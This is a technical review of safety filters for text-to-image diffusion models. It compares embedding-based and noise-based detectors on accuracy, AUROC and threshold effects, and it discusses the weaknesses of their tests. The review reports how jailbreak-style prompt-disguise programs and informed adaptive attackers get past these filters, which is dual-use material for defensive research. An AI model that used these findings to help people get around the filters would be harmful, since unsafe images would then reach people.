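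| MMA-Diffusion refused | 77.5% | 83.7% | 99.9% |
| Time per prompt | 168 ms | 352 ms | 0.64 ms |

Both earlier filters do worse here than in their own papers. Latent Guard's AUROC on SneakyPrompt was 0.887 when Liu and colleagues inserted the disguised wording into CoPro sentences, the style the filter was trained on. GuardT2I also scored lower when it was retested on I2P for the paper on IGD, a rival in-generation filter. The timings are harder to compare because Liu and colleagues timed only the mapping layer, and hardware or settings differed between papers.

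AEIOU's own figures need at least as much caution. It was the only one of the three filters trained on prompts from the test collection, and all the safe prompts were MSCOCO captions, from which Wang and colleagues had removed any with sensitive words. Trained on only five safe and five unsafe prompts, AEIOU reached 95.8% accuracy. The task is therefore probably easy, and a filter could do most of it by telling photo captions from other kinds of text. AEIOU also refused more than 96% of I2P prompts, although only about a third of the images those prompts produce are unsafe. A version trained without disguised prompts still caught at least 98% of the prompts in every disguised set. It may have learned to recognise unsafe meaning in any wording, but a filter that had only learned what captions look like would do equally well.

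The adaptive tests avoid this problem because they count unsafe images. Wang and colleagues tested 100 prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. An opponent who could only submit requests and see the results never succeeded. An opponent who had a copy of the text encoder and knew about AEIOU obtained images that human judges considered unsafe for 28 prompts, compared with 75 without AEIOU. Adding 25 of the successful prompts to the training data, with extra weight, reduced that number from 28 to 6. AEIOU offers real protection, but an informed opponent gets past it far more often than its 98.3% detection rate suggests.

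### Whether an embedding survives rewording

The main objection to embedding filters is that changing the text also changes the embedding. Many different embeddings can lead to a picture of a dog, and a filter is certain to treat two prompts alike only if their embeddings are identical. The filter learns which embeddings to refuse from examples, so rewording may move a prompt to a region that those examples didn't cover. The size of the change in the embedding is also a poor measure of how much the picture changes. Adding "with a dog" to a long description of a beach may barely move the pooled embedding, even though it puts a dog in the picture.

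Wang and colleagues argue that unsafe meaning is easier to detect in the hidden layers than in the final embedding. When they restricted AEIOU to one layer at a time, the middle layers of two CLIP encoders gave more accurate results than the first and last layers. But in T5 the later layers did best, so the benefit of using earlier layers depends on the encoder.

Their plots are weaker evidence. They reduce vectors with hundreds of dimensions to two, and groups that overlap there may be easy to separate in the full space. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGuider*, found that the encoder's final vector for the end of the text does separate safe prompts from disguised ones. The detection stage of their filter is a small three-layer network that reads only that vector. They report that at most 5.48% of attempts with disguised prompts succeeded, even for types missing from the training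 data. The separation was widest for prompts containing strange symbols, so part of what the network detects may again be unusual text. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the final embedding has lost the signal. Overlap between pooled embeddings is also not direct evidence against Latent Guard, which reads the vector of every token.

The same objection applies to the hidden layers, since rewording a prompt changes their activations too. Reading many attention heads at once raised the memory an informed attacker needed from under 10 gigabytes to nearly 50, but 28 of the 100 prompts still succeeded. Part of the original argument for embedding filters also doesn't apply to hidden layers, because the denoiser receives only the encoder's output. A head may therefore respond strongly to something that hardly affects the picture.

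Embeddings seem to preserve much of a prompt's meaning when somebody rewords it without a particular embedding filter in mind. This protection weakens when an attacker tailors the wording to the filter, and it doesn't automatically carry over from one encoder to another. *Keep It CALM* (2026) reports that removing a common "unsafe" direction changed unsafe prompts the most in CLIP, OpenCLIP and T5, but by different amounts, because each encoder arranges meanings differently. An operator who changes the encoder therefore has to retrain the filter.

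### What the embedding leaves out

The text encoder always turns the same prompt into the same embedding, so the embedding can't contain information about the picture that isn't in the prompt. It may, however, make the prompt's information easier for a small filter to use. Latent Guard, GuardT2I and AEIOU therefore have the same limit as prompt filters, min(q, 1 − q).

Embedding filters also miss everything the denoiser does with the text. Changing the denoiser's weights or the guidance scale can change the picture while c stays the same. In their adaptive tests, Wang and colleagues compared the original Stable Diffusion with a version altered by ESD, a method that retrains the denoiser to stop it drawing certain content. Without AEIOU, the opponent who could only submit requests obtained unsafe images for 46 of 100 prompts from the original and 5 from the altered version. ESD doesn't change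 the text encoder, so AEIOU would give any prompt the same score on both.

An operator can retune the threshold for each image model, but no threshold can distinguish between seeds, because a prompt's embedding is the same for every seed. The system in *InGuard* therefore uses an embedding filter only as its first stage. A classifier labels each prompt's embedding as unsafe, risky or benign. The system refuses unsafe prompts and adjusts the embeddings of risky ones to make a safe image more likely. Midway through denoising, a second detector checks an estimate of the finished latent and stops the generation if unsafe content is forming.

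## IGD: classifying the noise predicted at an early step

InGuard's second detector waits until denoising is well under way. In-Generation Detection (IGD), which Yang and colleagues proposed in August 2025, acts much sooner. It reads the predicted noise at step 5 of 50, and the system stops the generation if a small classifier labels that noise unsafe. (The lead author, Fan Yang, is not the Yang who led the work on GuardT2I.)

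### The argument from predicted noise

Yang and colleagues conclude that the predicted noise reflects how the model interprets the prompt, because the denoiser uses the prompt's embedding. They argue that two prompts that make the model draw the same thing should produce similar noise, even if their wording and embeddings differ. A classifier trained only on unaltered prompts should then recognise disguised ones too.

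If "A dog asleep on a sofa" and a reworded prompt start from the same latent and give the same estimated picture, their predicted noise is identical, because the latent and the estimate together determine it. But each request normally has a new seed, and the dog may be on the left of one picture and on the right of another. The predicted noise then differs almost everywhere, and the classifier has to find whatever the dog pictures still have in common. The argument above gives a reason to expect such a pattern but doesn't guarantee one.

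The picture also contributes little to the predicted noise at step 5. Schramowski and colleagues list noise levels for Stable Diffusion 1.4 that run from 0.00085 to 0.012, so the picture's weight in the latent, √(ᾱ_t), is roughly 0.1 at this step. The predicted noise is therefore close to the latent minus a tenth of the estimated picture, and the latent is still mostly the seed's random noise.

*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same link between predicted noise and the final image, but first removes the random part by subtracting the predicted noise from the latent to estimate x_0. It then trains a small network to score this estimate, using two safety checkers that examine decoded images as teachers. IGD's classifier can't do this subtraction because it receives the predicted noise without the latent.

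### Why the plots are weak evidence

Yang and colleagues support the argument with t-SNE, which draws data with thousands of dimensions as dots on a flat page. It arranges the dots so that points that are close neighbours in the original data stay together.

The first plots show the noise predicted at a random step for bicycles, boats, trains and three kinds of unsafe content, with 50 prompts for each. The dots group by subject, and the safe and unsafe subjects are largely separate, but bicycles are also separate from boats. The plots suggest that the noise carries information about the subject, but not that unsafe subjects share a pattern the classifier could use to recognize an unsafe subject it had never seen.

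Another pair of plots compares I2P's sexual prompts with versions disguised by the program Ring-A-Bell. The text embeddings form two groups, one for each kind of prompt, while the predicted noise forms one mixed group. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the disguise changed the embedding but not what the model was starting to generate.

A t-SNE plot can't support that much. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that readers can't always infer from a plot how strongly the original data clusters. In one of its examples, points at nearly equal distances from each other appear as two distinct groups. In another, adding one deliberately placed point makes data that divides easily into two groups appear as a shapeless blob. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 papers in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* and point out that the distances between groups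 in a plot are also unreliable. So separate groups of embeddings may be closer than they look, and a classifier may be able to separate embeddings that look mixed.

The comparison also includes no safe prompts, so it can't show whether the noise from harmless captions would have mixed in with the rest. Yang and colleagues don't state which seeds they used. If every prompt had the same seed, the random part of the noise would be nearly the same for all of them, and the prompts' effects would stand out. The plots would then be weak evidence about a service that picks a new seed for each request.

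Even a real gap between two groups of embeddings wouldn't mean that an embedding filter fails. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, existing filters handled Ring-A-Bell, the disguise used to illustrate the argument, well. GuardT2I had an AUROC of 92.09% on the original sexual prompts and 97.60% on the Ring-A-Bell versions. OpenAI's moderation API reached 99.97% on the Ring-A-Bell versions, higher than IGD's 99.02%.

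### The classifier and its results

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the predicted noise is a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each. IGD unrolls the grid into a list of 16,384 numbers and passes it through five fully connected layers. Yang and colleagues trained this network on 1,400 I2P prompts, 200 from each of the seven categories, and 1,400 MSCOCO captions. None were disguised prompts. Each input contains nearly six times as many numbers as there are training examples, so the network could probably memorise its training data, and only its results on new prompts are evidence of how well it works.

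The main test used 647 other I2P prompts and 647 captions. Yang and colleagues made the disguised prompts by altering 200 prompts from I2P's sexual category with five programs: MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell, SneakyPrompt, P4D and DiffZOO. Five of the seven rival filters worked only from the text: an openly available classifier, a toxicity scorer called Detoxify, and the moderation services of OpenAI, Alibaba and Microsoft. The other two were Latent Guard and GuardT2I.

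| IGD's results | Unaltered prompts | Disguised prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.96% | 93.94% | 92.45% |
| AUROC | 95.48% | 98.07% | 96.78% |
| False-positive rate at 95% recall | 26.12% | 7.44% | 16.78% |

IGD had the best average on all three measures. On unaltered prompts, however, it refused about a quarter of the captions when set to catch 95% of the unsafe prompts. At its usual threshold, it missed about 10% of those unsafe prompts. That miss rate and its accuracy of 90.96% imply that it refused about 8% of captions.

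Yang and colleagues also trained and tested the classifier on noise from other steps, using the unaltered prompts:

| Denoising step | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.96% | 84.47% | 80.76% | 83.62% | 85.01% | 88.18% | 90.26% |
| AUROC | 95.48% | 92.05% | 88.28% | 91.21% | 92.96% | 95.33% | 96.16% |
| False-positive rate at 95% recall | 26.12% | 35.09% | 53.63% | 42.35% | 35.70% | 26.43% | 20.56% |

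Yang and colleagues chose step 5 because it saves the most computation with little loss of accuracy. After step 5, IGD gets worse until step 15 and takes most of the run to recover. If the classifier were recognising the emerging picture, it should do worst at step 5, when there is least to see, and then improve. Perhaps the noise at step 5 still reflects the prompt fairly directly, and this effect fades as the latents diverge, while the picture becomes recognisable only later. In that case the early classification would depend more on the prompt than on the picture. Chance may also play a part, since the paper gives no results from repeated training runs.

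Combining the noise from three steps made little difference. With steps 10, 30 and 50, for example, accuracy was 90.19%. Combining all the steps raised it to 97.04%, but the filter then cannot give a result until the last step.

Accuracy was similar for three versions of Stable Diffusion. Average accuracy on unaltered prompts was 90.10% for version 1.4, 90.46% for 1.5 and 89.53% for 2.1. On disguised prompts, it was 93.77% for both older versions and 91.33% for 2.1. The false-positive rate at 95% recall varied more, from 3.87% for version 1.4 to 12.48% for 2.1.

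Yang and colleagues also compare IGD with methods that stop the model drawing unsafe content, but the results are hard to trust. They judged the pictures with a nudity detector, yet report that a model altered by ESD failed on 100% of I2P's hate prompts and only 76% of its sexual ones. Those figures would make more sense as the share of pictures in which the detector found nothing.

### How much of the lead comes from thresholds

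GuardT2I averages an AUROC of 92.03% but an accuracy of 58.45%, a gap that also appears in its results on individual sets of prompts. Its threshold was poorly suited to these prompts, whereas IGD had learned its threshold from I2P prompts and MSCOCO captions, the same mixture used in the test.

The false-positive rates allow a fairer comparison. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, a filter that catches 95% of the unsafe ones and refuses a share f of the safe ones has an accuracy of

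(0.95 + 1 − f) / 2

| Accuracy | Unaltered, as reported | Unaltered, at 95% recall | Disguised, as reported | Disguised, at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 57.5% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 80.1% |
| GuardT2I | 51.7% | 69.1% | 65.2% | 90.0% |
| IGD | 91.0% | 84.4% | 93.9% | 93.8% |

IGD's lead over GuardT2I shrinks from 29 points to 4 on disguised prompts and from 39 to 15 on unaltered ones, so thresholds explain much of the gap on unaltered prompts but not all of it. Yang and colleagues designed IGD to withstand disguise, but its lead in AUROC is also larger on unaltered prompts (8.3 points) than on disguised ones (1.2 points).

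IGD is the clearest example of the threshold problem. A version with three layers instead of five had an accuracy of 50.15% on unaltered prompts, about the same as guessing. But its AUROC was 96.47%, higher than the five-layer version's, and its false-positive rate at 95% recall was 16.07%. Yang and colleagues kept five layers because of the "clear improvement in accuracy", although moving the threshold would have made the three-layer version the better filter.

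Thresholds don't fully explain the rival filters' results. Alibaba's service has identical accuracy and AUROC in every test, as it would if it returned only yes or no, so there was no threshold to tune. GuardT2I makes two checks, and its accuracy may count both while its AUROC uses only the similarity score. Its 99.57% accuracy on Ring-A-Bell corresponds to one mistake in 230 verdicts. A score with a threshold that accurate would have an AUROC above 99%, but the reported AUROC is 97.60%.

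### What the disguised prompts tested

All seven rivals were 4 to 16 points more accurate on disguised prompts than on unaltered ones, the opposite of what we would expect if disguise made unsafe prompts harder to catch. One reason is that the unaltered set covers all seven I2P categories, while the disguised set comes entirely from the sexual category.

Yang and colleagues also tested the 200 source prompts before anyone altered them, which allows a closer comparison:

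| AUROC | Source prompts | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | SneakyPrompt | P4D | DiffZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 89.80% | 91.48% | 99.97% | 85.36% | 94.37% | 94.06% |
| Latent Guard | 66.85% | 67.12% | 78.60% | 69.52% | 79.62% | 67.13% |
| GuardT2I | 92.09% | 97.31% | 97.60% | 96.11% | 98.33% | 95.58% |
| IGD | 98.00% | 98.25% | 99.02% | 97.81% | 97.45% | 97.44% |

Most of the alterations made the prompts easier to detect, probably because they made the text look strange or more explicit. SneakyPrompt was the exception, lowering the AUROC of all five text-only filters by 0.5 to 8.5 points, while IGD's fell by 0.2. This is the best evidence in the study that classifying predicted noise is more robust to rewording than classifying text. It doesn't show an advantage over classifying embeddings, because Latent Guard and GuardT2I both did better on SneakyPrompt than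 on the source prompts.

IGD's own improvement on the disguised set also has little to do with disguise. Its false-positive rate at 95% recall was 26% on the 100 sexual prompts in the main test but 6% on the 200 source prompts, which were also unaltered and came from the same category of the same dataset. Small samples could explain some of the difference. Overlap with the training data could also contribute, because Yang and colleagues state that the 200 prompts are separate from the main test set but do not say whether they are separate from the training set.

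The five programs altered the prompts without access to IGD's scores, so the results apply to opponents who don't know that the filter exists. Yang and colleagues didn't test IGD against opponents who adapt their prompts to evade it. AEIOU did far better against opponents who didn't know about it than against one who did.

### Unsafe content or a different style

The difference in style between I2P and MSCOCO is a more basic problem, because it affects both IGD's training and its tests. Suppose dogs are the forbidden content, and the prompts come in two styles:

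| | Dog | No dog |
|---|---|---|
| Plain caption | "A dog asleep on a sofa" | "A cat asleep on a sofa" |
| Prompt by a user of an image generator | "sleeping dog, oil painting, soft light, highly detailed" | "sleeping cat, oil painting, soft light, highly detailed" |

If every forbidden example is an oil painting of a dog and every permitted example is neither a dog nor an oil painting, a classifier can succeed by detecting either dogs or oil paintings. A test with the same two kinds of prompt can't show which one it detects. IGD's training and main tests have this structure, with forbidden prompts from I2P and permitted prompts from MSCOCO.

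I2P's user prompts average 20 tokens, according to Schramowski and colleagues. *Microsoft COCO Captions* lists the rules for MSCOCO's caption writers, who had to describe the important parts of a scene in at least eight words, leave out minor details and give nobody a proper name. Reading the image model's computations doesn't remove the difference between these prompts and captions, because the style of a prompt affects the picture. For example, the model predicts different noise for an oil painting of a sofa than for a snapshot of one.

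Some evidence suggests that IGD responds to more than unsafe content. Schramowski and colleagues generated pictures from I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and their two classifiers judged 39% of them inappropriate. A filter that perfectly recognised such pictures would refuse about 39% of the I2P requests and almost none of the captions. Under the prompt-based labels that Yang and colleagues used, its accuracy would be about 70%. IGD's accuracy is 91%, so it must be detecting something that I2P prompts have in common even when their pictures are acceptable. That could be an artistic style, a dark theme or content just short of the classifiers' definition of inappropriate. The definition was narrow for nudity, and a broader one would raise the 39%, but probably not to the roughly 90% of I2P prompts that IGD refused.

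When Yang and colleagues trained a version of IGD to tell the seven I2P categories and the captions apart, it correctly classified 93.98% of the captions, while its best result for an unsafe category was 67.16%. This fits the idea that the captions stand out by their style, but I2P's categories are also harder to separate from one another because their content overlaps.

One additional test of IGD partly controls for style. It uses 500 toxic posts from the web forum 4chan. According to *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), earlier researchers kept posts whose sentence structure matched MSCOCO captions, then selected the ones that best described the pictures generated from them. IGD's AUROC on these posts was 94.78%, almost as high as on I2P, so it doesn't depend entirely on the way Stable Diffusion users write. But the posts still differ from captions in length and vocabulary. *Comprehensive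 Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the 4chan prompts an average of 8 tokens, while MSCOCO captions run to 12 to 15 words, and the vocabulary of abusive posts is very different from that of captions.

On the 4chan posts, Detoxify, the OpenAI and Microsoft services, and Latent Guard all did better than IGD on all three measures. The earlier researchers had selected the posts with an automatic toxicity scorer, which made them easy for text filters to catch. IGD's highest AUROC in the additional tests was 97.06%, on 404 prompts from Lexica, the website that also supplied the I2P prompts.

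A proper control would fill in all four cells of the dog table by including harmless prompts from the same users who wrote the unsafe ones, and unsafe prompts written like captions. CoPro's pairs, which differ only in the forbidden concept, would serve a similar purpose. The labels would also have to come from the pictures.

An even stricter test would use one prompt with many seeds. Suppose "Sunday afternoon in the park" gives a dog with 4 seeds out of 16. The wording and style are the same in all 16 runs, so a classifier that scores those 4 above the other 12 must be using information about the picture. Yang and colleagues did not run such a test.

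The comparison also omits a useful baseline, the same small network trained on the same 2,800 prompts but with the text embedding as input. None of the seven rival methods was trained on this mixture of I2P and MSCOCO, so IGD's lead could come from its training data rather than the predicted noise. AEIOU's success after training on only ten prompts suggests that a classifier based on the text encoder could do well here too.

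### A retest by another group

Li and colleagues retested IGD in 2026, setting each filter's threshold to refuse 5% of the same harmless prompts, which removes the threshold problem. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, IGD caught 87.05% of unsafe prompts on average and GuardT2I caught 39.87%. Violence counts for half of each average, and GuardT2I caught only about 21% of violent prompts. For nudity alone, IGD caught about 92% and GuardT2I about 58%. Li and colleagues were promoting their own filter, so they had no obvious reason to favor IGD.

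The gap is much wider than in the original study, even on prompts from the same dataset. IGD caught 95.45% of I2P's nudity prompts, while GuardT2I caught 50.08%. This supports IGD as a practical filter for Stable Diffusion. But Li and colleagues also labelled prompts instead of images, so their test can't show whether IGD responds to what the model will generate.

IGD did less well on newer models. Its average catch rate was 83.81% on Stable Diffusion XL, 79.76% on Z-Image and 75.92% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The last two use a different type of network and a different sampling method. On Z-Image, IGD caught only 36.85% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts, compared with 87.85% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. IGD still had a large lead over GuardT2I, which averaged between about 40% and 42% on all five models. But an operator can't assume that results from one image model will hold for another.

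IGD raised more false alarms on harmless prompts that sound risky. On 1,600 such prompts from OVERT, it refused 15.78% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 16.24% with 3.5 Medium, after Li and colleagues had adapted it with 200 other OVERT prompts. GuardT2I, which they didn't adapt, refused 32.50% and 26.13%.

CSTI, the filter that Li and colleagues propose, also acts early but uses a different signal. It compares the denoiser's internal activations with and without the prompt, starting from the same latent, and summarises the differences at steps 5, 10 and 15. Taking the difference should cancel much of the seed's effect. A linear classifier then caught 94.76% of unsafe prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Using step 5 alone, it caught 88.4% of nudity prompts and 85.2% of violence prompts across the five models, so a usable signal exists that early. CSTI refused 5.27% of the OVERT prompts with Stable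 Diffusion 1.4, about a third of IGD's rate.

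## NDM and UniNDM: detecting implicit sexual prompts from the first step

In *NDM*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on the noise predicted at the first of 50 denoising steps, before any image has formed. They focused mainly on implicit prompts that lead to sexual images. When the classifier flags a request, the system either refuses it or tries to steer the image towards something acceptable.

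### Whose intention?

Image models learn associations from their training data. If many park photographs in that data include dogs, the model may add a dog to "Sunday afternoon in the park" even though the prompt doesn't mention one. Sun and colleagues argue that sexual content appears in the same way. An ordinary description of a person can lead to nudity because similar captions accompanied nude pictures in the training data.

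They call the problem "implicit sexual intentions" and include disguised prompts in it. People who disguise prompts want the unsafe picture, but others who type implicit prompts may not. Yang and colleagues use similar language for IGD, writing that predicted noise reflects "generation intents".

*Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) shows why the word is misleading. It examined prompts from Lexica in which users specifically asked for clothed figures. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 still drew nudity, apparently because the prompts also contained names associated with erotic art. Stable Diffusion XL produced safe pictures for all 29 implicit prompts in the study's human evaluation, so the nudity depended on the model.

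When a filter stops such a request on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the picture may have been unsafe, but that isn't evidence that the user wanted an unsafe one. An operator that suspends accounts after several refusals could punish people for the model's associations. Those associations also vary between products. *Position* (2024) reports that the Stable Diffusion versions of the time tended to produce sexual and violent pictures from implicit prompts, while Midjourney and DALL·E tended to produce violent and disturbing ones. More than 17% of DALL·E 3's pictures were unsafe, despite its filters.

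### How the detector works

NDM's classifier receives the predicted noise as a list X of 16,384 numbers and processes it in three stages:

1. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training examples vary most. NDM keeps two of them, so each list becomes a point on a plane.
2. Linear discriminant analysis, which AEIOU also uses, finds the line across that plane that best separates the sexual examples from the safe ones. Each point becomes a single number, its position along the line.
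3. A support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups, chooses the cut-off.

The complete decision is

F(X) = sign(wᵀ · W_ldaᵀ · W_pcaᵀ · (X − μ) + b)

where μ is the average of the training examples, W_pca and W_lda hold the directions from the first two stages, and w and b set the cut-off. A positive result means that the system flags the request.

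Suppose a model's predicted noise had only four numbers, and the filter had to detect dogs. For one request, X − μ is (0.8, −0.4, 0.4, 0). If the two PCA directions are (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), multiplying and adding gives the point (0.8, 0.4). Discriminant weights of 0.6 and 0.8 turn this point into a single number, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.8. If w is 2 and b is −1, the result is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the filter flags the request. Another request, at the point (0.3, −0.1), gets 0.1 from the discriminant and −0.8 overall, so it passes.

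All three stages are linear, so together they compute one weighted sum of the 16,384 numbers and compare it with one threshold. This makes NDM much simpler than IGD's five-layer network and much less able to memorise its training data.

Sun and colleagues trained it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 500 sexual prompts from I2P and 500 MSCOCO captions. For detection, they raised the guidance scale from 7.5 to 12.5 to strengthen the effect of the text. The scale changes how the system combines the predictions made with and without the prompt, not the predictions themselves, so the classifier presumably takes the combined prediction as input.

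### Detection results

| Share of prompts flagged | I2P (sexual) | SneakyPrompt, set N | SneakyPrompt, set P | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word blacklist | 39.6% | 41.5% | 39.0% | 46.2% |
| Latent Guard | 30.6% | 21.5% | 31.5% | 78.9% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 41.2% | 52.6% | 42.9% | 69.4% |
| NDM | 93.8% | 95.5% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

NDM did about as well on the three disguised sets as on I2P, although its training included no disguised prompts. It took 0.95 seconds per request, compared with 12.3 seconds for generating the image and running the safety checker. But the disguised prompts were not designed to evade NDM. Also, neither text filter in the comparison was a language model acting as judge, the type of prompt filter best able to recognise an implied subject.

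The table also counts every prompt as unsafe, regardless of the image it produces. In a separate test by Sun and colleagues, an image classifier labeled the unprotected model's output as sexual for only 60.7% of the I2P prompts. A perfect image filter would therefore have scored about 61% in the I2P column, 33 points below NDM. NDM must have flagged at least 84% of the prompts that didn't lead to a sexual image, even if it caught every prompt that did.

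The real share of explicit pictures may be even lower. A second program, which looks for exposed body parts, found 298 in the I2P pictures from the unprotected model. If the model made one picture for each of the 931 prompts, at most 32% of the pictures contained any. The two programs clearly use different definitions, and NDM's 93.8% is far above both figures.

The I2P test probably includes NDM's training prompts too. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) reports 931 nudity-related prompts in I2P. Sun and colleagues tested the same number and don't mention leaving out the 500 they used for training. Any overlap matters less than it would for a larger classifier, and it can't explain the results on disguised prompts. The difference in style between I2P and MSCOCO, which also complicates IGD's results, is a bigger concern.

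Sun and colleagues don't report how many harmless prompts NDM flags. For 1,000 MSCOCO captions, the version that redirects flagged requests produced a set of images very close to the unprotected model's, with an FID (a statistical distance between two sets of images) of 0.3. This is indirect evidence of few false alarms on captions, but the classifier had learned from MSCOCO captions as its examples of safe prompts. Harmless prompts written by users of image generators would be a harder test.

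### Steering the picture instead of refusing

In the redirecting version, a flagged request goes to a language model, which examines the nouns, verbs and adjectives and lists what the picture might show that it shouldn't. For "The start of a sled race in Alaska" on a service without dogs, the list might be "huskies, dog team, harnesses". The system uses this as a negative prompt, c_neg, in place of the empty prompt in the guidance formula:

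ε̃ = ε_θ(x_t, t, c_neg) + s · [ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, c_neg)]

If one entry of the predicted noise is 0.3 with the user's prompt and 0.4 with the negative prompt, a scale of 7.5 gives −0.35. The result is below 0.3, which puts it further from the huskies' value of 0.4.

The system also adjusts the starting noise to keep any one word from dominating the picture. For each meaningful word, it adds up the cross-attention weights in the region where that word has the most influence, and takes the largest total. It then changes the starting noise in small steps until this total falls to 70% of its original value or it has made 30 attempts. Other methods, including the one in *Disciplined Diffusion*, redirect an image without changing the starting noise.

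Sun and colleagues compared this version with other methods, including SLD, UCE and RECE. SLD, from the paper that introduced I2P, steers generation away from a fixed list of unsafe concepts. UCE and RECE edit the weights of the denoiser's cross-attention layers.

| Share of prompts giving sexual pictures | I2P | SneakyPrompt, set N | SneakyPrompt, set P | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
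| No protection | 60.7% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 90.9% | 78.5% |
| SLD, medium | 35.4% | 48.5% | 46.0% | 87.3% | 36.8% |
| SLD, maximum | 8.5% | 9.0% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| UCE | 35.1% | 44.0% | 43.0% | 81.6% | 31.7% |
| RECE | 18.4% | 28.0% | 32.0% | 69.4% | 13.9% |
| NDM, redirecting | 9.8% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 31.7% | 6.3% |

NDM clearly beat UCE and RECE. SLD at its maximum setting was slightly safer than NDM on four of the five sets, but its pictures for harmless captions matched the text less well, with a CLIP score of 27.3 against 30.8 for NDM and 31.3 for the unprotected model. Sun and colleagues claim an average reduction of more than 85%, but the reductions in their table average about 83%. They report the best of three trials for each method, so a gap of a point or two is weak evidence that one method is better.

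The FID comparison exaggerates NDM's advantage in image quality. FID here measures distance from the unprotected model's own images, and NDM doesn't alter the images for requests it doesn't flag. SLD, UCE and RECE score between 54 and 60, but Stable Diffusion 2.1, a different model, scores 58.8 even though its images match the captions best.

Redirecting is much less reliable than refusing on MMA-Diffusion. NDM failed to flag 4% of those prompts, yet 31.7% produced sexual images, so the correction must have failed for more than a quarter of the flagged ones. This happened even though NDM used a stronger adjustment of the starting noise for this collection, to 60% instead of 70%, because its prompts are more explicit. A real service wouldn't know in advance which collection a request resembled. The published code also needs an external language model for the correction, which adds cost and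 means sending flagged prompts to another provider.

### What one pass over pure noise can show

At step 1, the latent contains only the seed's random noise, so the classifier's input is the output the denoiser computes from that noise and the text embedding c. If every request uses the same seed, the starting noise and the prediction without text never change, so the result depends only on c. NDM would then be an embedding filter with an extra computation, and the limit min(q, 1 − q) would apply to it. It could still outperform an ordinary embedding filter, because the denoiser's output may reveal associations that the text encoder doesn't have.

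There is some evidence that such associations matter. Friedrich and colleagues found the direction that separates the average embedding of 400 unsafe prompts from that of 400 safe ones, and removed it during generation. The share of unsafe pictures was 15.6% before the removal and 16.8% after, a difference within the margin of error. The unsafe content therefore didn't depend on one simple feature of the embedding, so the denoiser may contribute to it.

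If each request has its own seed, the classifier's task is harder. PCA ignores the labels and keeps only the two directions with the most variation, so it would discard the prompt's effect unless that effect stood out from the differences between seeds. The high guidance scale makes the effect more likely to stand out because it multiplies the prompt's contribution by 12.5. Good results with varying seeds would show that sexual prompts change the noise strongly and consistently.

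Sun and colleagues don't state which arrangement they used. The guide to the code, lorraine021's *NDM* on GitHub, doesn't mention seeds either, and tells users to download two ready-made sets of training noise. A classifier trained with one seed may fail on noise from others. If so, an operator would have to run the check with the training seed and then start again with a random one.

In the NDM paper, Sun and colleagues found that the same sexual prompts could produce safe or unsafe pictures depending on the seed, which sets the starting noise. Adjusting only this noise cut the share of I2P prompts that produced sexual pictures from 60.7% to 31.2%, while a fixed negative prompt cut it to 33.1%.

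Friedrich and colleagues measured the same effect across many subjects by generating pictures from 256 prompts with 16 seeds each. On their model, 57% of the prompts never gave an unsafe picture, 40% gave one with some seeds but not others, and 2% gave one with all 16. The prompts that varied by seed produced nearly nine-tenths of all unsafe pictures, and a filter that ignores the seed can't avoid mistakes on them.

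In principle, a first-step filter could do better. When the sampling method adds no fresh noise, the seed and the embedding together determine the finished picture, so all the necessary information is present at the start, but it is hard to extract. *Early Semantic Commitment in Diffusion Sampling* studied pairs of runs from nearly identical starting noise. Some pairs ended in pictures with different content, and when averaged over many pairs, a difference between these and the other pairs appeared very early. But a probe tested on unseen seeds could predict the outcome for individual pairs only later, when the latent contained more of the picture. NDM's single weighted sum of the first prediction is therefore unlikely to extract the necessary information.

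The signal's change over time also suggests that it comes mostly from the prompt. In Sun and colleagues' plots, sexual and harmless prompts are furthest apart in the first few steps and then gradually mix. They conclude that the text has more influence at the beginning. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) found a similar pattern in diffusion transformers, a newer type of denoiser. A classifier using attention features distinguished categories of risky content with nearly 100% accuracy at the first step and about 94% at the last. This decline, like IGD's after step 5, is the opposite of what we would expect if the classifier were recognising the emerging picture.

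This evidence better supports a more modest description of the signal. *SP-Guard* (2025) compares the change in predicted noise caused by a user's prompt with the change caused by an unsafe concept. It uses the similarity between them as a proxy for how unsafe the prompt is, and sets the strength of its correction to match. CSTI, by Li and colleagues, uses the same kind of difference, which should cancel much of the seed's effect.

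### What UniNDM changes

*UniNDM* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to diffusion transformers. In these models, text and image share attention layers, so the separate cross-attention maps that NDM uses to adjust the starting noise are not available in the same form. Huang, Sun and colleagues replace that stage with guidance restricted to particular regions of the picture. They report substantial improvements over SLD, UCE and other methods on both transformers and the older U-Net denoisers, which Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses. This extension is useful because IGD caught fewer unsafe prompts on newer models.

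Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for the early signal. They derive a measure of how concentrated the meaning is in the predicted noise and show that it grows with the square of the timestep. The timestep is highest at the start of generation, which would explain why sexual and harmless prompts are easiest to separate then.

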